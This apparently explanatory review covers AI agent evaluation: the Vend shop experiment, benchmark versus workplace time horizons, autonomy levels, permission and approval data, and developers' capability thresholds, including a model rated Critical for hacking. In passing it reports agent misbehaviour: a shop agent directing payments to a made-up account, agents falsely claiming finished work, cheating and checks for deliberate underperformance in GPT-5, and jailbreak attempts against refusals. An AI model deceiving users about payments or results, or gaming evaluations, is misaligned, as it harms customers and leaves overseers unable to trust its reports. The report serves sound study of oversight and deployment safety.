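The real shop lost money, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than quadrupled its starting money on average in early results from the Vending-Bench simulation. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

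The simulated customers in the first Vending-Bench couldn't ask for a discount, so the benchmark couldn't test whether an agent would give in to customers who pushed for one. The agent in the real shop did give in. Its customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who enjoyed finding out what they could get away with. Ordinary shoppers might have pushed the agent less, so a month in one office is weak evidence about shops in general. In a later phase, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, although staff could still talk them into bad deals.

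### Are benchmark horizons a hundred times too long?

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what agents can do at work. The forecasts he criticizes include *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Naam compares models' 80% time horizons on benchmarks with those in the workplace. He estimates the benchmark horizons by converting models' scores on Epoch's index into hours on METR's scale, and takes the workplace horizons from OpenAI's data and similar data in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

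For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the workplace horizon at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. Naam also uses the benchmark horizon of the leading model as of 1 September, which is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's workplace horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. His explanation is that benchmark tasks must be machine-gradable, so they leave out the messiness of real work.

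According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier and more verifiable. The dispute is over how large this gap is and what it means.

METR did not measure the 26.7-hour figure. Its November results reportedly put the leading agents at about a working week, or 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, the slopes found for earlier models imply an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Dividing that by Naam's 12 minutes gives a ratio of 20 to 50, instead of 133. At 50% success, the ratio of 40 hours to the 2 hours 10 minutes in the table above is about 18. These figures are rough, but a gap of this size would still make it a mistake to read benchmark hours as hours of office work.

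The choice of 80% also makes the workplace figures look worse than the data support. OpenAI estimates how long tasks would take a person, and such estimates are often wrong by a large factor. These errors put some short tasks among the long ones and vice versa, so the success rates in the two ranges look more alike than they should. The fitted curve is then too shallow and reaches 80% only at very short tasks.

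People change what they delegate as agents improve, and OpenAI cautions that this could affect its comparison over time. Suppose that in June agents succeed at 80% of clear tasks and 10% of vague ones, and researchers delegate only clear tasks. By October, agents succeed at 90% of clear tasks and 30% of vague ones, but researchers now delegate equal numbers of each. The measured success rate falls from 80% to 60%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

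This is a good reply to Naam's claim that progress at work is much slower than on benchmarks. The error could also be in the opposite direction if researchers have learned which tasks agents are good at and stopped delegating the rest. The table gives another reason to doubt Naam's claim. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6 months reported for METR's suite, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The slow growth Naam describes may be specific to high reliability.

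But changes in what researchers delegate do little to explain the gap at any given time. Researchers presumably hold back many tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the delegated tasks may well be easier for agents than the rest of the job.

Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections from critics. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work, whereas test authors intend every task to have a solution. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 80% of them, and an 80% horizon would be meaningless.

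The size of the effect depends on how many tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks in each range were, agents would have completed 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks in October and 41% of the possible four-to-eight-hour ones. The implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 33, and the 50% horizon would rise to about three and a half hours. This would remove half of Naam's gap at 80% and less than half of the gap at 50%.

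It's hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to the agents without knowing how often people succeed at the same assignments under the same rule against interventions. Few would expect a new colleague to complete 80% of research assignments without asking a question, and the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human work that their projects had already merged.

The two horizons may measure different quantities, in which case they don't contradict each other. METR counts the hours a capable newcomer to the project would need. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, they could do in one hour what would take a newcomer several. A benchmark run also ends in a pass or a failure, whereas a researcher may step in on work that would have passed without help.

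This is the strongest reply, but accepting it means accepting much of Naam's argument. If an hour on a benchmark and an hour of office work are different units, forecasters have to convert benchmark hours before using them in a scenario about replacing office workers. A factor of three for familiarity with the code and a factor of two for impossible tasks would reduce a 20- to 50-fold gap to about 3- to 8-fold. Nobody has measured either factor, so the remaining gap could be much larger, or there could be almost none.

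Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data Naam used. Epoch's results give this some support, since Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on real tasks. However, it still fell short of the standard for an employee on every task. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data on delegated tasks.

### What a high score justifies

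When a task has a clear specification and a quick, reliable check, a high score is good evidence that an agent can do similar work on real jobs, as long as somebody applies the check. The agent's value then depends heavily on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and a failed attempt is worthless. Before checking, the agent saves an average of 1 hour 23 minutes per task. Delegating still saves more than an hour if checking takes 15 minutes, but it loses 37 minutes if checking takes two hours.

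A company should therefore try an agent on a sample of its own tasks before relying on a benchmark, and should count the time its staff spend reviewing and repairing the agent's work. It should also consider the harm from errors that staff miss, which may matter more than the average saving if the agent edits customers' bank records.

A high score on checkable tasks is much weaker evidence that an agent can do work that needs judgment. It shows that the agent has many of the necessary skills, such as writing code and running experiments, but not that it can choose the right experiment or notice that a result is worthless. Experts have to grade samples of the actual work, as Epoch and METR did, because there is currently no good substitute for their judgment.

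An AI that does well on tests but poorly on real jobs may still be dangerous. Some of the most dangerous work, such as breaking into computers, is easy to check, and an attacker can discard failed attempts that an employer would reject. Low success rates on OpenAI's research tasks are therefore little reason to discount a high score on a hacking test, although a real target may have defenders that the test lacked.

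The gap is more relevant to fears that agents will take over AI research, since researchers have to decide which ideas deserve their time and computing power. In June, METR thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and its poor choices on the open-ended task fit that view. But an AI company could reorganise its research to suit its agents, with more automatic checks and many more cheap experiments, so the agents' success rates under the present division of labour are only weak evidence of what they could achieve after such a change.

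## How much autonomy do people give AI agents in use?

People who deploy an agent can allow it much less autonomy than it is capable of. A bank, for example, can require a clerk to approve every command. Researchers have described such arrangements by classifying agents by the help they need and by the permissions in their code. AI companies have also begun to publish data on what their customers allow agents to do.

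### Levels defined by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user. They illustrate the levels with one agent, whose model and tools don't change, and a user who asks it about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

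| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises pages on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's advice and preferences along the way |
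| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only for passwords, problems it can't solve and consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues think these distinctions would improve developers' safety policies, which often set thresholds for what a model can do entirely alone. A level 5 agent might pass a test of earning money by itself, while a level 4 agent fails because nobody is there to approve a payment. If one click from a user would have let the level 4 agent pass, the two agents are about equally risky.

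They propose a test that would reveal this, called an *assisted evaluation*. The evaluator chooses a success rate *T* and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent falls short of *T*, the evaluator repeats the tasks with a standby user who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on how little help it needs to reach *T*.

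The bank could test its agent this way on 20 batches of customer records, with *T* at 80%. The results might look like this:

| Round | Help available | Batches cleaned correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 2 | Approvals and passwords | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| 3 | Also advice, such as which spelling of a name to keep | 17 of 20 (85%) |

The agent is therefore at level 3. An ordinary capability test would have given a score of 40% without showing that several failures were due to a missing approval or password. But the level depends on the threshold *T*. The same agent would be at level 4 with a threshold of 60%, and at level 2 or 1 with 90%. Twenty batches are also too few to be sure of the level, since 17 successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 62% to 97%.

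The standby user also affects the result. A clerk who has worked at the branch for years will give better advice than a newcomer. At the lowest levels of autonomy, the person does so much of the work that success is weak evidence of the agent's ability. Repeating the tasks up to five times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the agent's expected level.

The levels can also be hard to apply. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried them while piloting a survey of software developers. Participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the final survey used a plain five-point scale instead.

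### Scoring an agent from its code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, assess an agent by reading its scaffold code, without running the agent. They score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern the agent's possible impact: which actions it can take, and whether it works in a sealed-off environment. The other three concern oversight: whether exchanges between agents have a limit, when the agents consult a person, and what records the system keeps.

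Many of the scores come from a few settings. AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, has a human-input setting with three values. With "always", an agent asks its user for input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until someone tells it to stop, and with "never", it doesn't wait for human input.

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight received the highest autonomy score for actions, generally because they could run any code, and seven received it for human involvement. Agreement between the researchers was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Developers can add their own tools, which makes it harder to establish everything an agent can do. Most applications kept AutoGen's default settings, so the framework's designers had largely decided how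 much supervision these agents would get.

Code inspection takes few resources and can't cause an accident, so it could cover far more agents than an assisted evaluation. But it would give a scaffold the same score whether it runs a weak or a strong model. It also can't show how often an agent depends on its user in practice. For example, even with the "always" setting, AutoGen can send an automatic reply after a delay and let the agent continue.

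An assisted evaluation captures these interactions but can miss differences in how much damage an agent could do. The bank's agent would be at level 3 whether it worked on a copy of the records or on the live database, but someone inspecting the code could see the difference immediately. Neither method shows what happens after customers get the agent and change its settings.

### What users of Claude Code allow

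Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It measured *turns*. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

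Turn duration is a weak proxy for autonomy because it also depends on the task and the speed of the model. Anthropic sells a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast as the standard one. At that speed, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on writing would take 18 minutes, even though the user gave the agent the same freedom. A turn can also be long because the agent spends half an hour waiting for a slow program, during which it makes no decisions.

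The measure also misses agents that work in parallel. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. Buteau, in *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, cites a 99th percentile of 71 hours of agent work in a day among OpenAI staff. That takes about three agents running around the clock, though each turn could be short.

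Permissions are more direct evidence of how much autonomy users give an agent. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step.

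This is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users supervise as closely as beginners. A longer turn gives the user more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt set off about 5 actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. If new and experienced users differed by as much, new users would interrupt 1 time per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. There may also be a selection effect. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such keen users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

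The later study also measured who made the decisions and found that, on average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. A single autonomy level would hide this difference, because a user can keep tight control of the plan while leaving almost all of the execution to the agent.

Newer data suggest that people are delegating larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users requested at least one task that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual users who had requested a task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. Both figures count requests, whether or not the agent succeeded, and both can rise because people use the product more. If 1% of a person's requests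 are for very long tasks, the chance of making at least one such request is 18% over 20 requests and 87% over 200.

### A model's rating of a million actions

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool by an agent, for its February study. The calls came from companies that build their own agents on its models. Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and an autonomy of 10 meant the agent seemed to be acting independently of human instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

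| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a hidden means of stealing access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a computer system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most calls were low-risk, and few groups scored high on both measures. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. About 80% of calls came from agents with some visible safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

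The sample may also understate rare dangers. An agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times, while one that makes a single large payment counts once. Anthropic also left out types of action that only a few customers used, to protect privacy. On the other hand, many of the riskiest calls probably came from security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

Labels assigned by a model need checking because its mistakes may all be in the same direction, which a larger sample would not correct. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, the calls Claude labelled as having no person involved nearly always had none, but some of those it labelled as involving a person did not. The 73% of calls labelled as involving a person is therefore an upper bound. If people were involved in 60% of calls and Claude mislabelled a third of the others, the result would be 73%.

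Some labels are easier to check than others. In the later study, automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as writing or modifying code. No such record exists for risk, and a person might well give unsupervised trading a risk score above 2.2. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared a model's estimates of how long tasks would take people with human estimates, on only 34 samples. The model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones on average.

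### Approval without attention

Permissions can also make an agent look more closely supervised than it is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem to read plans more critically. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether.

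In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, a model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was promoting the checker. Still, the low rejection rate suggests that requiring human approval may provide little protection in long sessions.

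Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness in their survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, not a statistically significant difference. The figures are self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar command can be reasonable. But developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check the agents' actions less closely, so they don't appear to have compensated with more careful approval.

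On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. Many users will therefore have automatic approval without having chosen it, so later figures for its use will be harder to compare with the February ones.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. If so, agents could start doing much more on their own as soon as people loosened the agents' permissions, even if the models didn't improve.

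As part of its evidence for an overhang, Anthropic reports that the longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that users gradually learned to trust an ability that already existed, although they may also have been slow to switch to newer models. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But this could also happen without an overhang, if people intervened less because the agent had improved.

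Anthropic also compares METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, but still treats them as a sign of overhang, meaning that agents could handle more autonomy than they are given. The five hours are the time a person would need, and an agent working seven times as fast would finish in about 42 minutes, so the longest turns may already be close to the measured limit. The 45-second median could just mean that people mostly ask for small tasks.

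Whether a model can handle a task also depends on how often the user can accept failure. An agent with a five-hour time horizon at 50% success is dependable only on much shorter tasks, so a cautious customer might supervise most of its work. The overhang could therefore be large or absent, depending on whether the user can easily discard failures.

A rival explanation is that people hold back because agents are less reliable on real work than on tests. The success rates on research tasks delegated inside OpenAI and developers' own accounts both fit this explanation. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65% of developers, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished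 when parts of the work were missing or broken.

However, reliability doesn't seem to fully explain how much autonomy developers give agents. In the survey, differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Cautious users would be expected to vary permissions more by activity, since agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. The differences between developers may reflect habit or temperament, but they may also reflect the code each developer works on, because an agent that is dependable on one project may struggle on another. The other 70% of the variation could include such differences between projects, along with errors in the answers.

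In 59% of the answers, developers asked for limits on what agents can do, a clearer view of their actions, or ways to undo mistakes. Some of these developers might give the same model more autonomy if its errors were easier to contain. To that extent there is an overhang, but people would need better tools before they could use it safely.

Even users who trust an agent may not have time to direct it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. This shortage of attention is partly a reliability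 problem, because people would need to read much less if they could count on the work being right.

Spending data suggest that people still direct most business use. Kharazian's *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Agents working evenly through the week would use about 14% of their tokens on Sundays. But as a reader commented on the post, an agent that answers customers without human help will still be busiest on weekdays if customers mostly write then.

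An experiment could separate these explanations by giving randomly chosen users more permissions and comparing the results, including the damage from mistakes. Existing comparisons are weaker evidence. Anthropic says that business users of its automatic checker submit about 25% more code changes than others, but these users chose to adopt it, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality.

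How much autonomy people give an agent probably varies from one action to another, even for the same user. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for adjusting a coding agent's autonomy as it works, draws on a survey in which developers wanted strict control over some files and actions and much lighter control over others. A developer may waste time approving harmless edits and, in the same session, approve a command that deletes a database without looking at it closely. Permissions can also change much faster than users' habits. Anthropic announced its new default for Claude Code only a week before it took effect.

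## How does a measurement become a deployment decision?

Before customers can set any permissions, a developer has to decide whether to release the model at all, and on what terms. A time horizon of 12 hours doesn't settle this until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable and worked out what a model of that ability could do. METR's 2024 protocol implies roughly these steps:

1. Choose a tolerable risk, such as a probability of catastrophe.
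2. Use threat models to find the lowest capability at which a model could exceed that risk. This is the capability threshold.
3. Measure the model.
4. Raise the score by a margin for improvements that may come after the test.
5. Compare the adjusted score with the threshold.
6. Deploy the model, add safeguards, restrict access or pause.

METR's example of a tolerable risk is a chance of catastrophe below 1% over a lab's lifetime, which may require a chance below 0.1% over its next few increases in scale. The two figures are consistent if a lab takes about ten such risks, since ten independent risks of 0.1% combine to just under 1%. The 1% limit is a choice about how much danger to impose on other people, so no experiment can show that it is right, and there is good reason not to leave it to the developer alone.

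Linking the risk to a threshold is harder because it requires an estimate of how likely a model with a given score is to cause a catastrophe. In 2024, METR had no general set of thresholds that it felt able to defend. The threshold also depends on what the developer wants to do with the model. METR distinguishes between keeping a model's weights, using the model inside the company, deploying it and building an improved version. It might be safe to sell access to a model through a monitored service but unsafe to publish its weights, because anyone with the weights could train away the model's refusals.

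### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours. The next full test is 8 months away, horizons are doubling every 4 months, and experiments with prompts and tools suggest that better elicitation could multiply the horizon by 1.5. Then

adjusted horizon = 2 hours × 2^(8/4) × 1.5 = 12 hours

If the developer's threshold is 16 hours, it can deploy the model. If the threshold is 10 hours, the developer has to treat the model as above the threshold, even though the measured horizon is only a fifth as long.

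The margin includes eight months of growth to cover further training and any successors that the developer uses before the next test. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't recall the downloaded copies after a later test, so the margin has to cover whatever anyone might add to the model.

The result is sensitive to every input.

| Change to the example | Adjusted horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
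| Start from the top of the confidence interval, say 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Doubling time of 3 months | 19 hours |
| Next test after 4 months | 6 hours |

Two of these changes would take the model past a 16-hour threshold. Testing more often is the simplest way to keep the margin small. The developer could wait almost ten months with the original inputs before the adjusted horizon reached 16 hours, but less than six months starting from 4 hours.

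Doubling times can also change quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A developer who relied on the older figure would have planned for time horizons to double over eight months, while the newer figure implies a 3.3-fold increase. Later models exceeded AISI's projections.

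### The argument from inability

If a model is below the threshold after adjustment, its developer can argue that it is safe to deploy because it is too weak to cause the harm. Safety researchers call this an argument from inability. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model's inclinations, its users' honesty or the strength of the safeguards. When the adjustment accounts for retraining, the argument holds even if someone steals the weights.

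In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, METR considered, among other threats, whether the model could automate AI research or replicate itself outside human control. It measured a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes, and judged these too short for the model to do either. Its conclusion also allowed for further incremental development of similar models.

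METR also had to show that the low score was genuine. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. The argument therefore needed evidence about the model's reasoning and information that only the developer had, in addition to the time horizon.

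Three months later METR applied the same argument to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR called the model a low-risk incremental improvement because its horizon was on trend and OpenAI had made no "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". This argument saves a lot of work, but small increases can add up. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year without any single release looking like a jump. METR guarded against this by projecting the horizon forward and comparing the projection with a fixed level of concern, which seems essential.

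Models now far exceed METR's 2024 safety bound, a horizon of one hour. METR thought the bound would hold even if the developer then built a version with four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms). METR calculated horizons differently in 2024, but that can't explain the gap between one hour and the working week that the leading agents reportedly manage now.

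Exceeding the bound doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because METR did not claim that danger began just above one hour. But the model's developer can no longer use the bound to justify a release. The developer has to either defend higher thresholds for particular harms, or admit that the model might be able to cause those harms and rely on safeguards and evidence about its behaviour.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how the case for safety changes as it becomes harder to rule out the risk that AI systems sabotage the organisations using them. While the risk is merely plausible, the case may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Once the risk is harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to include monitoring, restrictions on what models can access, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

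### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Google DeepMind published a third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. All three documents have thresholds for AI that does AI research.

| Threshold | What a model would have to do | Evidence | Action |
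|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | A reasoned case in a public risk report every three to six months | Much stronger security, logs of all critical AI development and systematic alignment checks |
| OpenAI: High | Help each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would | Automated tests and expert assessments | Security controls |
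| OpenAI: Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Automated tests and expert assessments | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Regular early-warning tests, then a safety case | Stronger security, and a review before release or large-scale internal use |
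| Google DeepMind: automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | As above | As above, with a higher level of security |

None of these thresholds is stated in hours. A time horizon can be part of the evidence, but someone still has to judge whether an agent that completes week-long software tasks could replace a research team.

The companies also rely less on general autonomy as a trigger for safeguards than they once did. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024 it reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, because it no longer thought the original level of ability called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy and self-replication as research subjects but sets no thresholds for them that would trigger safeguards. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold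 for systems with "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", but it applies only if people rely heavily on those systems and give them extensive access to sensitive assets.

Anthropic's definition of doubled progress is demanding. If a normal year's progress in capabilities equals what a ninefold increase in effective compute would bring, a year at double the pace equals what an 81-fold increase would bring. Progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and automation must plausibly explain much of the difference. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

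Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept progress from slowing. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace this year, but AI tools kept it at the usual pace. The tools would have doubled progress compared with a world without them. But Anthropic wants to detect a runaway process in which AI improves itself ever faster, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect one. METR's November report of a possible twofold speed-up at Anthropic would therefore not be enough by itself to cross the threshold.

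Anthropic wouldn't necessarily stop development or deployment even if a model crossed a threshold. It promises to delay both if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with such a model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. It doesn't promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments don't cover.

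OpenAI's framework defined which models would count as Critical, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to them. OpenAI had to work out its responses in August 2026, when a model reached that level.

### A model crosses the line

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

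OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model still in development. It therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

Further tests strengthened the case for a Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its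 first for any model, in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

The rating and the Hugging Face break-in together slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covered.

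OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

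By then OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was incapable of the harm, so the release depended on its safeguards. In tests with attempts to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt had the average 8.5% chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and looks for suspicious accounts. No single score can establish its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because that conclusion is a judgment about how they work together.

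### An outside test in December

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided a check from outside the company. Zero Energy is a simulated corporate network, the hardest AISI has built. Unlike the designers of most hacking exercises, AISI planted no weakness for the agent to find, and the network had passed a security design review.

GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Eight months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI found that it completed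 an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. So the result is evidence of the models' abilities, not of what a customer could do with the public version. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network (at 95% confidence), but they are weak evidence about other networks, especially ones with alert defenders.

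AISI considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. That seems right for the part of the definition about attacking well-protected targets when given a general goal, although a simulation with a head start can't fully confirm it. The result is less informative about whether the models can find unknown flaws in many real systems. Irregular tested that more directly in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

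The test also affects people outside AI companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A threshold in a developer's policy can delay one model, but defenders also have to prepare for similar models from companies with weaker policies.

### What the law requires

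The company policies began as voluntary documents, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for laws in the European Union, California and New York. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce those risks. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice adds detail and covers hacking and loss of human control.

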